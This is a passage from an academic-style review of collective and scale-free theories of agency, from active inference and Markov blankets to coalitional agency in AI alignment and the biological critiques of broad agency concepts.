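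Now for free energy. A bacterium that goes on existing must mostly find itself in the conditions that are typical of living bacteria. Friston expresses this with a *generative model*, a probabilistic description of how outside states produce sensory ones. The *surprise* of a sensory state is −ln *p*(*o*), so an improbable state has a high surprise. Since surprise is usually too hard to calculate, the theory substitutes *variational free energy*, *F*, which is never smaller:

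*F* = *D*[*q*(*e*) ‖ *p*(*e* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*) ≥ −ln *p*(*o*).

Here *q* is the system's current guess about the outside, and *D* measures how far that guess is from the best one the evidence allows. *D* is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Suppose the bacterium's model gives sugar a probability of 80%, whatever the pond is really like, and the receptor is empty. The model gives an empty receptor a probability of 26%, so the surprise is about 1.35. If the bacterium keeps its guess at 80%, *F* is about 1.86. Lowering the guess to 31% reduces *F* to 1.35. In the theory, perception is this kind of change to the guess. To reduce *F* further, the bacterium has to act. If it swims until the receptor is full and corrects its guess again, *F* falls to about 0.30.

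The expectation of sugar serves as a set point. This account of perception and action is called *active inference*, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on it to think about artificial agents.

Nobody supposes that bacteria calculate how to minimise free energy. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) states that one can describe any system that maintains a stable boundary as minimising free energy. This principle doesn't require the system to be alive, so an AI collective could qualify. It is also not obvious what would exclude a stone, although a stone does very little that could be called action.

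### Blankets within blankets

Much of a body cell's environment consists of other cells. Each cell has its own Markov blanket, and the body has a larger one that includes its sense organs and muscles. If both the cells and the body count as active inference agents, the question is how the body's model depends on its cells.

Waade and colleagues, who include Friston, built a small group. One member copied whatever came in from the environment and passed it on to between 4 and 100 internal members, who each voted for an action. One last member counted the votes and acted. Each internal member's blanket consisted of the signal it received and the vote it cast, while the first and last members formed the group's blanket.

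The task was a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gave the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the others gave it 20% of the time. The members already knew these odds. The relevant property was their *action precision*, or how reliably each chose the arm it thought best. Waade and colleagues then treated the group as one subject, as a psychologist might treat a person, and estimated the group's action precision from its inputs and actions alone.

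When the members were identical and the last member chose each arm with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the group's precision equalled theirs. When the members' precision varied, the group's was close to their average. But when the last member always took the most popular arm, the group became much more decisive than its members, and more so as it grew. For example, if each of a hundred members picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the other two 20%, a proportional vote picks the best arm 60% of the time, while the most popular arm is almost always the best one.

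In a fourth experiment, the members wanted different outcomes, and the group's measured precision dropped sharply. Waade and colleagues note that an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with very low precision. So a group of determined members who disagree may look from outside like a single agent with almost no preferences.

These results are useful for understanding how a voting rule changes a group's character. They are less informative about collective agency, because in the first three experiments the group had the same preferences as every member, and Waade and colleagues specified the Markov blanket themselves.

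Earlier simulations had a similar limitation. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* reports that when group patterns, including body shapes, first emerged in such models, all the members had to share the same generative model. In *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry*, Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues, including Levin and Pezzulo (2022), apply this approach to embryos. Their simulated cells start with a model of the whole target shape and work out from signals which part each should become. When the researchers gave cells the wrong degree of confidence in those signals, the shape came out wrong. They also predicted that thioridazine, a drug that may reduce such confidence, would cause defects in frog embryos, and it did. But a drug that interferes with signalling might deform an embryo for many reasons, and every cell in the model had the collective goal from the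 beginning.

In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins and colleagues (2022) derived a group's model mathematically instead of estimating it. A spin glass is a network of units that each point up or down and push one another towards agreement or disagreement. They showed that a collective of specially designed agents behaves like such a network, and that the network as a whole performs a kind of inference by sampling. They called the equivalence "very fragile" because simple changes to the agents or their interactions broke it.

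A better test would be a group that uses information no member has. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulated schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each simulated fish slows down where it is darker and otherwise responds only to its neighbours. No fish estimates which way the water gets darker. But if two fish some distance apart swim at different speeds, the difference reflects how the light changes along the line between them, and the speed of a third fish off that line provides the same information for the other direction.

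Heins wrote a model that pools these differences into one estimate for the school. With 64 fish, the estimate pointed close to the true gradient, with a cosine of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With 256 fish, the cosine was only 0.54, because the gradient varies across a large school. The estimate was also overconfident in large schools. With 128 fish, its squared error was about three times what the stated uncertainty implied. The estimate helped predict where the school went next when combined with the school's tendency to keep its direction.

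This comes closer to a group-level belief than anything in the voting experiments. But Heins computed the estimate from the positions and speeds of all the fish, and the idea that the school's own movements carry out the inference remains a hypothesis. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the estimate became worthless, but the shuffling changed only the data going into the estimator, not the fish themselves. The results are good evidence that a school contains information about the gradient, and weaker evidence that it infers anything.

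### A boundary in the model or in the world

The best-known criticism of these ideas is about the Markov blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of the concept, which Baltieri (2021), in a summary of the preprint, calls "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a tool for simplifying calculations in a model, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be the real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues object to moving from the first to the second as though the mathematics justified it.

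The model of the bacterium could also include the sugar in the film of water touching the membrane. Once that is known, the protein provides no further information about the rest of the pond, so the film of water is a blanket too. The statistics give no reason to choose the membrane over the film, and the modeller chose the membrane by already knowing where the cell ended.

Markov blankets are also very common. In a row of dominoes, each one separates those before it from those after it. And if two things each have a blanket, the two blankets together separate both insides from everything else. A bacterium in a pond and a cat in another country have a joint blanket, and so do the ten thermostats that ignore one another. So having a blanket can't distinguish a collective agent from an aggregate.

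Some commentators went further than Bruineberg and colleagues. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing (2022)* argues that the definition is so flexible that it blurs the difference between observing a system and intervening in it, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". *The emperor has no blanket! (2022)* argues that Friston blankets would not do what their supporters want even if we accepted them.

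Blankets have also been criticized as too rare. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium (2022)* argues this using two standard models of systems that, like living things, are not at equilibrium. A blanket can fail, for example, when the system has memory. Suppose the bacterium's protein still reflects what the receptor registered a minute ago, and sugar tends to stay where it is. Then the protein carries information about the pond that the receptor's present state does not, so the receptor no longer screens off the inside. Using the receptor's whole history instead of its present state can repair this. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery (2025)* says that blankets must exist in this version of the theory, which answers the objection that they are too rare but hardly helps with the objection that they are everywhere.

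Among defenders, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two uses where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp line. Kiefer and Hohwy challenge the criticism from a realist position in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. A realist can say that scientists know boundaries only through models, and that finding a blanket in the best model of a cell is the usual sort of reason to believe the cell has one. That seems right but incomplete, because it needs a way to choose the best model, and the film of water shows that conditional independence doesn't provide one.

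The 2025 detection paper offers a more practical answer, an algorithm that detects moving blankets so that nobody has to draw the boundary by hand. The paper defines an object by the flow of information across its blanket. This makes the boundary less arbitrary, but the algorithm identifies objects, and most objects are not agents.

Waade and colleagues note that active inference works as a model of behaviour whether or not one accepts the free energy principle. A researcher could fit one model to a group as a single agent and another to its members separately, then disturb the group and see which model better predicts how the group responds.

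## Scale-free theories of artificial agents

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want for practical reasons a single mathematical theory that covers the competing tendencies inside an AI system, the system itself and a group of such systems. *a phylogeny of agents* considers a hypothetical firm run entirely by AI agents. One could describe the firm as a market, a system that predicts its surroundings or a single maximiser, and it might look aligned under one description but misaligned under another. Checking each agent separately might also miss a goal that only the firm as a whole had.

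### Wholes and parts of the same type

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued for such a theory in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), through a dialogue with the AI model Claude. Kulveit applies Dennett's intentional stance to a whole and its parts at the same time. If it helps to treat both as agents, the whole is a superagent and the parts are its subagents. These levels can be nested, as when a corporation contains departments, which contain employees. A superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. A university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but much less than any of its members.

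Kulveit wants a theory whose objects have the same mathematical type at every level and represent something like beliefs and goals. It should also describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains agency by taking it from its employees. Theories of voting fail the first condition because when ten agents vote, the result is what Kulveit calls a contract, which has no beliefs or goals. It can't cast a vote in some larger body, so a federation of such groups would need a different theory. Kulveit finds active inference more promising because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs.

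Before game theory, people's understanding of conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and board games, and few would have expected mathematics to unite it. Kulveit hopes for a similar breakthrough in scale-free theories of agents. The comparison is a reason to look for such a theory, but not much evidence that one exists. If one does, it might help with AI systems whose training gives them separate tendencies towards helpful and harmless answers. It might also help AI systems serve people whose own desires conflict. Kulveit would also like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

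### Coalitional agency

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, sketched a scale-free theory called coalitional agency. He began with the two best existing candidates and found fault with both.

The first is expected utility maximisation. An agent has probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function that gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest average utility. The theory keeps beliefs and goals separate, but both depend on the same concepts, and it doesn't explain how goals change when learning changes those concepts. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier statement of Ngo's view, gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. If the believer later concludes that there are no souls and no heaven, they have to abandon that goal or change it into another, perhaps avoiding torture in this life.

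Active inference works better because it treats a goal as a belief that the agent acts to make true. Ngo objects that the parts of an active inference agent simply cooperate, whereas separate agents can bargain, threaten and deceive. The agent's outer boundary then becomes a privileged level. Waade and colleagues did simulate groups whose members wanted different outcomes, but those members could only vote, not make deals.

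Merging two expected utility maximisers is also awkward. Suppose programs A and B share a computer that can run one job each night. A values a climate simulation at 1 and everything else at 0, while B values a protein simulation at 1 and everything else at 0. The standard merger gives the new agent a weighted sum of their utilities:

*U* = *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>.

If *w* is above ½, the merged agent runs the climate simulation every night, and if *w* is below ½, it never does. At exactly ½ it is indifferent, so a penny's difference in the electricity bill could make it run the same program every night. Tossing a coin seems fairer, but the agent can't prefer the toss to both certain outcomes, because the toss has an expected utility of ½*w* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½, which never exceeds the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*. The same is true of every utility function over these two outcomes,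 because the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its results.

Multiplying the two programs' expected utilities gives a different answer. If *p* is the probability of the climate simulation, the product is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when either simulation is certain and highest at *p* = ½. This rule violates the independence axiom of utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change which of them an agent prefers. The product rule ranks the two simulations equally, since both score zero. But if each is mixed with a 50% chance of the protein simulation, the climate mixture ranks higher because it gives both programs a chance. *Coalitional agency* cites the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's arguments against this axiom as a major influence.

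The difficulty does not arise in every case. If the programs could divide a ten-hour night, and each valued its share at the square root of the hours, maximising an equally weighted sum would give them five hours each (2√5 is about 4.5, while giving one program the whole night yields √10, about 3.2). One could also count "climate simulation after a fair toss" as a separate outcome with a higher utility, but redefining outcomes in this way would let a utility function fit almost any behaviour.

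Ngo's stronger point is that a merger that depends on what the programs report about their own utilities gives them a reason to lie, and that the loser of a coin toss has a reason to break the deal. Ngo therefore expects agents to bargain over procedures that each member does best by following honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

Ngo proposes different procedures for a group's beliefs, actions and values. Beliefs would come from a prediction market, in which subagents buy and sell bets about what will happen and the price serves as the group's belief. Actions are harder because a subagent can profit by predicting one part of a plan but must control every part to carry it out. Subagents would therefore bid at auction for control and collect the reward if the plan worked, so none would gain by bidding more than it expected to earn. No later event can show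 who was right about values, so subagents would vote on them. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Random ballots can make compromise better for both programs, but each still has an incentive to break the agreement. Suppose the computer could also run small versions of both simulations, worth 0.7 to each program. If each votes for its favourite, each expects 0.5, and if both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. But if A votes for the climate simulation while B votes for the compromise, A expects 0.85 and B only 0.35. The programs therefore need some way to hold each other to the agreement. *Coalitional agency* acknowledges that binding agreements are hard to explain without an outside enforcer. It suggests that an agent may keep its past selves' promises so that its future selves will keep its own. This is more plausible for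 one agent over time than for two strangers.

Ngo's main hypothesis is that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. The group would have beliefs (the market's prices) and goals (the results of its votes), and could itself join a larger group, as Kulveit requires. Ngo presented the hypothesis as tentative, and nobody has proved it.

### Would a coalition collapse into one maximiser?

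*Why Not Subagents?* responds to an older argument that a market of utility maximisers can be impossible to exploit even if it has no settled preference between some options, and so isn't a utility maximiser itself. The paper argues that the market's members will sign contracts with each other until the market does have settled preferences. Suppose two programs, A and B, must both consent to any change. One offer would give A 3 units and take 1 from B, and another would do the reverse. Each program vetoes the offer that hurts it, but if they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. Enough agreements of this kind would commit them to accept every offer that raises their combined total, and the pair would then act as a maximiser of that total.

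Sceptics add that successful coalitions tend to look unified. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but an observer can predict how it drifts and catches prey much as if it were a single jellyfish. Not all agents need subagents, either. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the results by a fixed rule, with no internal bargaining.

Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers would behave alike if planning were nearly perfect. When planning is worse than that, a subagent that cannot follow a clever plan may still have learned that such plans usually fail, and the agent does better if that subagent can influence the decision. *Coalitional agency* treats the single-minded maximiser as a limiting case, in which the drive to make all goals consistent wins every bargain. This defence is reasonable for imperfect agents, but it makes the theory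 harder to refute, since it fits both quarrelling and united groups.

Two programs that had collapsed into one maximiser by making contracts would be a clearer case of a collective agent than two that were still bargaining. A toy model in a comment on Kulveit's dialogue supports this by attributing intent to a set of agents only if some beliefs and some utility function would make their joint decision uniquely best. Two players who each toss a coin can pass this test separately, if each believes that the other's choice depends on its own. They fail as a pair, because no utility function makes a random mixture uniquely best. Programs A and B, which share their computer by coin toss, would also fail, although Ngo would presumably see this as a fault in the test.

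### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, made part of this programme precise, and the work appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome's utility to agent *i* is the logarithm of the probability *P<sub>i</sub>* that the agent gives it. They chose the logarithm because language models train on the same quantity. To merge agents, they multiply the probabilities, each raised to a weight β<sub>i</sub>, and rescale:

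*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*)<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup>.

The weights sum to 1, and *Z* normalizes the probabilities so that they also sum to 1. The result is another probability distribution, so a whole has the same type as its parts.

A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose two equally weighted subagents choose among three plans. One gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the other 90%, 2% and 8%. The merged agent's probabilities are about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%, and each member's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the group is more likely to choose the plan they both favour. Averaging their probabilities would have lowered it to −0.417.

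Lee and colleagues proved that averaging the members' probabilities can never make every member better off. With only two outcomes, multiplying them can't do so either. If one member gives an outcome 90% and the other gives it 70%, the merged probability lies between the two, and the member that gave 90% loses. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can benefit every member, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this. A member can also gain even if some of its own subagents don't, much as a company can profit from a merger that harms one of its departments.

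This measure of benefit can credit a merger with a gain that each subagent could have made alone. In the example, the merger helped by making the choice more decisive, but either subagent could have raised its own expected utility to −0.105 by always choosing the first plan. Lee and colleagues also proved that any agent of this kind can be split mathematically into any number of different subagents. Finding such a split in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model contains those subagents. Lee and colleagues say that the subagents need not match any identifiable circuit or persona.

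They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be kind can make it easier to prompt into hostility. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. They show that if a kind persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, and no similar persona loses weight, an opposed persona must gain weight. This follows almost directly from the requirement that behaviour barely change, so it explains the effect only where training keeps behaviour that close. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a different formalism, causal games.

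### The Law of the Stack

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) asks how much freedom a system's parts need. He defines intelligence as adapting with little data and energy, and grants that current language models may beat many living things if one measures performance instead. He treats a system as a stack of layers, in which each layer implements the one above it. A model runs on a software library, which runs on a chip, and an organ is the behavior of its cells.

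Bennett focuses on which layers can adapt. Spreading a job across many graphics processors distributes the work without delegating control, since a processor removed from the cluster doesn't go on pursuing a goal. Bennett and Levin both think that cells do have goals of their own.

A *policy*, in this theory, is a constraint on what a layer does. Its *weakness* is the number of further commitments that remain compatible with it. The Law of the Stack states that

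ε + |*O*| ≤ 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the weakness of the policy at one layer, |*O*| is the number of correct outputs at the layer above, and ε is the utility there, meaning how many options the weakest correct policy leaves beyond those outputs. The proof is a counting argument. The lower policy leaves *n* possibilities open, each of these supplies at most one term to the layer above, and *n* terms can form at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Three open possibilities allow no more than 8 combinations, and ten allow no more than 1,024.

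In most AI systems the software adapts while the chip and its instruction set stay fixed, and Bennett compares these systems to inflexible bureaucracies that adapt only from the top down. But the theorem limits the upper layer by how much the lower layer leaves open, not by whether the lower layer can change. A fixed layer with just 64 open possibilities permits about 18 billion billion combinations, so a chip can be fixed and still leave a great deal open to the software. Bennett would answer that a fixed layer determines which distinctions the software can draw, and cannot change when a task requires others. That may well be right, especially where energy is scarce, but it depends on the hardware and the task. The theorem also assumes that each layer has a finite vocabulary, and it sets only an upper limit.

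The evidence so far is indirect. Bennett cites experiments in which a system that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110 to 500%. These results support weakness as a guide to learning, but they have little bearing on layers. For a more direct test, Bennett proposes keeping the objective at the top the same, varying which lower layers may adapt, and comparing how fast the systems learn.

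Bennett also describes how a collective can break up. Suppose one agent can do *a* or *b* and another can do *b* or *c*, so they share *b*. If a manager forbids the first agent to do *b*, they no longer share a policy, but each can still act separately. Bennett likens this to cancer and speculates that overly strict safety rules could break up an AI system in the same way. The logic holds in the example, but under looser rules the agents might settle on a shared policy that nobody wanted.

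### What a scale-free theory may leave out

Another objection is that a theory with the same form at every scale may omit what makes the scales differ. How far ahead an agent plans may depend on how quickly its rivals can eliminate it. For example, a company can invest for ten years only if no competitor can bankrupt it sooner. How widely an agent's members cooperate may depend on whether they survive or fail together, as the ants in a colony mostly do. Computation also uses resources, and a market among a thousand subagents might use more than its better decisions gain. Bennett acknowledges that a layer with more options may take more resources to search, and that his theory does not yet track resources over time.

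A scale-free theory could take as inputs how agents are selected and the resources they use, just as one law of gravity gives different orbits for different masses. None of these theories yet does this in a way that would predict how a particular group behaves. For example, two teams of AI agents might use the same markets, auctions and votes. If developers replaced agents one at a time in the first team but replaced the second only as a whole, selection in the first team would favour agents that looked after themselves.

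## The case that this picture is too permissive

If the same theory covers cells, chess programs and companies, the words "agency" and "cognition" may no longer mean much. Critics of the many-scales view make this complaint in three forms that are easy to confuse. Some say the concept is too broad, because it includes things that don't belong. Some say it is empty, because calling something an agent explains nothing about it. Others say it is only a metaphor, which may be useful but isn't literally true.

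A concept can have any one of these faults without the others. Mass is a very broad concept, since every stone and star has it, but physicists use it to explain a great deal. The eighteenth-century idea of a vital force applied only to living things and explained nothing about them. Nobody thinks that "selfish" genes have motives, but the metaphor has helped biologists predict how animals treat their relatives. Answering one charge may therefore not answer the others. For example, when Levin points out that a chunk of granite has no agency, he shows that his concept excludes something, but not that it explains anything.

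### States that can be false

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks that researchers on basal cognition define cognition too broadly. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims sets out Adams's 2018 argument and replies to it. Adams starts from *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. A belief that the house is on fire can be false, but smoke can't, even though it is a sign of fire. Adams holds that cognition requires states that can be true or false in this way and that are built from concepts.

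Adams gives the example of someone in a warming room. When she senses the warmth, she also senses that the air molecules are moving faster, because these are the same event. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Adams believes bacteria and plants have nothing like this thought. They take in information and adjust their behaviour, often very well, but nothing inside them represents the world truly or falsely. In his view, biologists who literally mean that this is cognition are describing something other than cognition.

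A theory can require that minds be able to represent things accurately or inaccurately and still count nonhumans as having minds. The philosopher Tyler Burge sets this requirement for perception and concludes, speculatively, that perception extends as far as spiders. Adams's criterion, as Sims presents it, doesn't mention being alive, so a machine with the right kind of representations might meet it.

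Adams appeals to what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", and Sims replies that these scientists study a good deal that involves no concepts. For instance, a baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land. Adams could say that such research isn't about cognition, but he would then be using his criterion to decide which research counts, so he could no longer use the research to support the criterion.

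Sims also proposes a more modest kind of intentionality. If condition A regularly comes before condition B, and an organism has learned or evolved to respond to A by preparing for B, its internal state is directed at something that hasn't happened yet. Sims adds that the preparation must use resources now to keep the organism stable later. *E. coli* bacteria reduce their oxygen-based metabolism before oxygen runs low, and purslane, a common weed, grows away from plants that will later compete with it for light. These states come close to allowing the kind of error that Adams requires. If the usual warning came but oxygen stayed plentiful, the bacterium would have prepared for something that didn't happen.

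Sims's account excludes more than Levin's. Reflexes do not count as cognitive because they respond only to what is already present, and a simple thermostat would be excluded for the same reason. A moon that slows down as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit is excluded because it has learned nothing and has no internal condition to protect. Sims also excludes a swimming robot that avoids water too hot for its motors, because it could stay at the right temperature while its battery ran down. In a living cell, by contrast, the parts depend on one another, so a failure in one threatens them all. Sims concludes that even if every organism has some cognition, much of what organisms do is not cognitive.

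Sims's reply is effective against the appeal to scientific practice, but his continuum is less convincing. He ranks intentional states by how far into the future they reach. A tree that sheds its leaves in October is preparing for conditions months away, which is further ahead than most chess players look, but it would be odd to rank the tree's state above the player's. Sims acknowledges other dimensions, such as whether a state's contents can be combined into new ones, but sets them aside, even though they are close to what Adams cares about.

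### Whether agency explains anything

The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne make the charge of emptiness in *Biological agency* (2025). They reject the idea that all organisms have a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. A bacterium swims towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants, and biologists can explain how it swims by studying its molecules. A woman trains for a marathon because she has formed the goal of finishing one. According to DiFrisco and Gawne, yeast, ferns and mammals share no further kind that needs a name of its own.

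DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that a system's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. Animals reliably reach death from many different starting points, and one that a vet rescues will still die later. If persistence and plasticity were enough to identify a goal, death would be every animal's goal. Similarly, when a stem cell dies without maturing, its behaviour fits both a failed attempt to mature and a successful attempt to die. They therefore ask for some detectable feature, other than the outcome, that shows what the goal is.

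This demand is fair, and the cybernetic definition can meet it. A thermostat has a setting that an engineer can find and change before the room reaches any particular temperature, whereas nothing in an animal compares its present state with death and acts to reduce the difference. The objection works only against people who infer goals from end states alone.

DiFrisco and Gawne add that people see purposes too readily. In a 1944 animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around one another, and viewers report that the big triangle is chasing the small one. In later experiments, people judged statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Some people who rejected such statements when they had time to think accepted them when they had to answer within about three seconds.

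The science writer Philip Ball defends biological agency against this critique in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, arguing that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. Photosynthesis is the name for what the absorption of light and the splitting of water achieve together, so nobody complains that it explains nothing beyond those processes. Ball says agency is likewise something to be explained. Natural selection produced it, just as it produced vision, but someone who knows that eyes are useful still has to find out how they work.

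Ball's main example is a hare running from a fox. Selection explains why hares flee, but not whether this hare, which is tired and close to cover, will turn left or right. Ball wants a theory of agency to describe how organisms in general combine internal state, past experience and competing goals into a decision. He is right that "it's adaptive" does not explain how a decision happens. But DiFrisco and Gawne also rely on physiology, which bears on the hare's turn. And "photosynthesis" is a useful label because it refers to similar reactions in many organisms, while it is not yet clear that the decisions of hares and bacteria have anything so definite in common.

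Ball replies that Heider and Simmel designed the movements in their animation to suggest a story, so viewers correctly detected a purpose and were wrong only about where it was. But his next reply shows how easy it is to see a pursuit that isn't there. According to Ball, DiFrisco and Gawne illustrated their critique with a version of the animation in which a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, chases a bacterium. He answers that this is as much a pursuit with a goal as the fox's chase of the hare, and he credits the phage with feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't propel themselves and reach bacteria by drifting into them. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, which Ball mentions in a later essay, is a much better example because the cell changes direction when the bacterium does.

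That essay, Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026), concedes that no proper theory of agency exists. Ball lists questions that such a theory would have to answer, including how organisms determine their goals and whether anyone can measure how much agency something has. Henry Potter, who has worked with Kevin Mitchell on agency, told him that the main way to make it a scientific concept is to develop indicators for measuring its different dimensions. So even defenders of the concept say that the research programme for agency in general has yet to be built.

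DiFrisco and Gawne end with a challenge to show what the concept can do that existing methods can't do better. Levin can give a more direct answer, because he and Resnik argue that a framework proves itself through the experiments it prompts, and his group has run a long series of them. It is therefore hard to maintain that his version has no research programme.

It is harder to show that the experiments needed the concept. Levin and Resnik accept that it takes decades to see how fruitful a framework is. A quicker test would be to ask two teams to predict how a tissue will respond to an untried disturbance, with one team reasoning from the tissue's supposed goals and the other from its known signalling pathways. If the first team regularly succeeded, that would be good evidence that the concept is not empty.

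### Agents that make themselves

Other critics agree with Levin that agency is real and much older than brains, but restrict it to systems with organisational closure, in which the parts produce and maintain one another. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed an influential definition of this kind. On their account, an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. Its relation to those surroundings must be asymmetric, in that the agent is itself a source of their interactions. It must also have its own norms, by which its actions can succeed or fail.

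A bird and a leaf in the same wind illustrate asymmetry. The wind moves both, but only the bird spends energy to change what the wind does to it. The philosopher Álvaro Moreno also emphasises organisms' ability to change the conditions they face, as a bacterium can do by swimming somewhere else. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around too, but it fails the other two conditions because a factory made it and a dirty floor is bad only for the people who live there.

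The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger uses the contrast between organisms and machines to argue that artificial agents aren't proper agents. Jaeger (2023) calls algorithms automated tools for computation and accepts that they may outdo people at particular tasks, so doing better at them would not refute him. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, which interviewed him in 2026, he thinks the fundamental difference is that organisms can judge which problems are relevant.

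Jaeger directly criticised Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME) in a 2024 blog post, *Why TAME is lame*. Matthew Segall, a philosopher sympathetic to Levin, summarised the post in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology*. According to Segall, Jaeger thinks that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and evolution, and that Levin's experimental work already presupposes a particular metaphysics. Segall disagrees with the second point. He thinks Levin uses words like "mind" as tools and mostly leaves the metaphysics open.

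When someone draws a line between organisms and machines, Levin usually points to mixtures of the two, such as his patient with a brain implant. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a talk from February 2026, Jaeger argues that people couldn't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. Organisational closure suggests why. A body makes and repairs its own hip bone but can't make or repair a titanium one, so each replacement breaks a link in the network of parts that sustain one another.

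But closure also seems to come in degrees, because some of the links can break while the rest hold. A woman with an artificial hip and a pacemaker still produces nearly everything else in her body, and few people would say she is less of an agent than before.

Even so, gradual evolution guarantees that there were intermediate cases, but not that everything lies somewhere on the scale. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that although flight evolved gradually, saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little explains nothing. Levin and Resnik note that ion channels and neurotransmitters, which brains use, are much older than brains. That is true, but feathers are also older than bird flight, and nobody calls having feathers a low degree of flying.

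Colonies are a problem for any view that gives individual organisms special status. A honeybee colony raises its own workers and builds its own comb, and it passed the relocation test that Bourrat and Barron proposed. So did some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that encode the enzymes that copy them elsewhere in the genome. Surprisingly, this makes a piece of DNA a better candidate for having goals than a liver. An organisational theorist could reply that a retrotransposon lacks closure because it relies on the cell to make those enzymes. The colony is harder to dismiss, and the theorist may have to accept that some agents are made of organisms.

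The claim that norms come from self-maintenance is also questionable. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer anaemia and liver damage and die soon afterwards. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. If an animal's norms come from maintaining itself, the mating males are failing by their own standards. One could say instead that they are maintaining their lineage, but then the norms no longer belong to the individual that acts. DiFrisco and Gawne use the example to argue that biologists can tell whether such behaviour is adaptive only by counting offspring.

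In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific account of agency to locate agency among the causes of events and to show that explanations can't do without it. Organisational accounts seem to do well on the first requirement because biologists can trace how a cell's parts maintain one another. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that they meet the second, since describing those processes already explains what the cell does, and the word "agency" adds nothing.

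If the organisational theorists are right, no present AI system or population of such systems is an agent in their sense. Such a population might still have goals in the cybernetic sense, as it might under Lyon's definition of cognition.

### One purpose or several

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, comes closest to criticizing talk of agency as metaphor. He distinguishes the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. He told Ball that "agency" is very often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond in different ways, which biologists have always known about.

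*Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes how Okasha orders concepts of agency from minimal to maximal. Under the minimal concept, an agent is anything whose actions are driven by an internal force, which would seem to include a clockwork toy. The maximal concept requires an action to express a prior mental intention, which excludes bacteria and perhaps most animals. The concepts in between require norms of some kind. People who disagree about whether a cell is an agent may just be using different concepts of agency.

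Okasha accepts as-if talk only for things with *unity of purpose*, meaning that their traits all contribute to a single overall goal. A gazelle's heart, eyes and instincts all help it to survive and reproduce, so it makes sense to ask what the gazelle is trying to do. But sometimes an organism's parts work against one another. Certain genes in male mice reach nearly all of the offspring, instead of the usual half, by disabling the sperm that don't carry them. The more genes that behaved like this, the less sense it would make to describe a mouse as pursuing one goal.

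Researchers can apply the same condition to groups, with the advantage that they can look for conflicts among the members. If they assume too early that a group has a single purpose, they may not look. Bourrat and Barron recall that biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This view hid a more complicated situation, in which the workers collectively control the queen.

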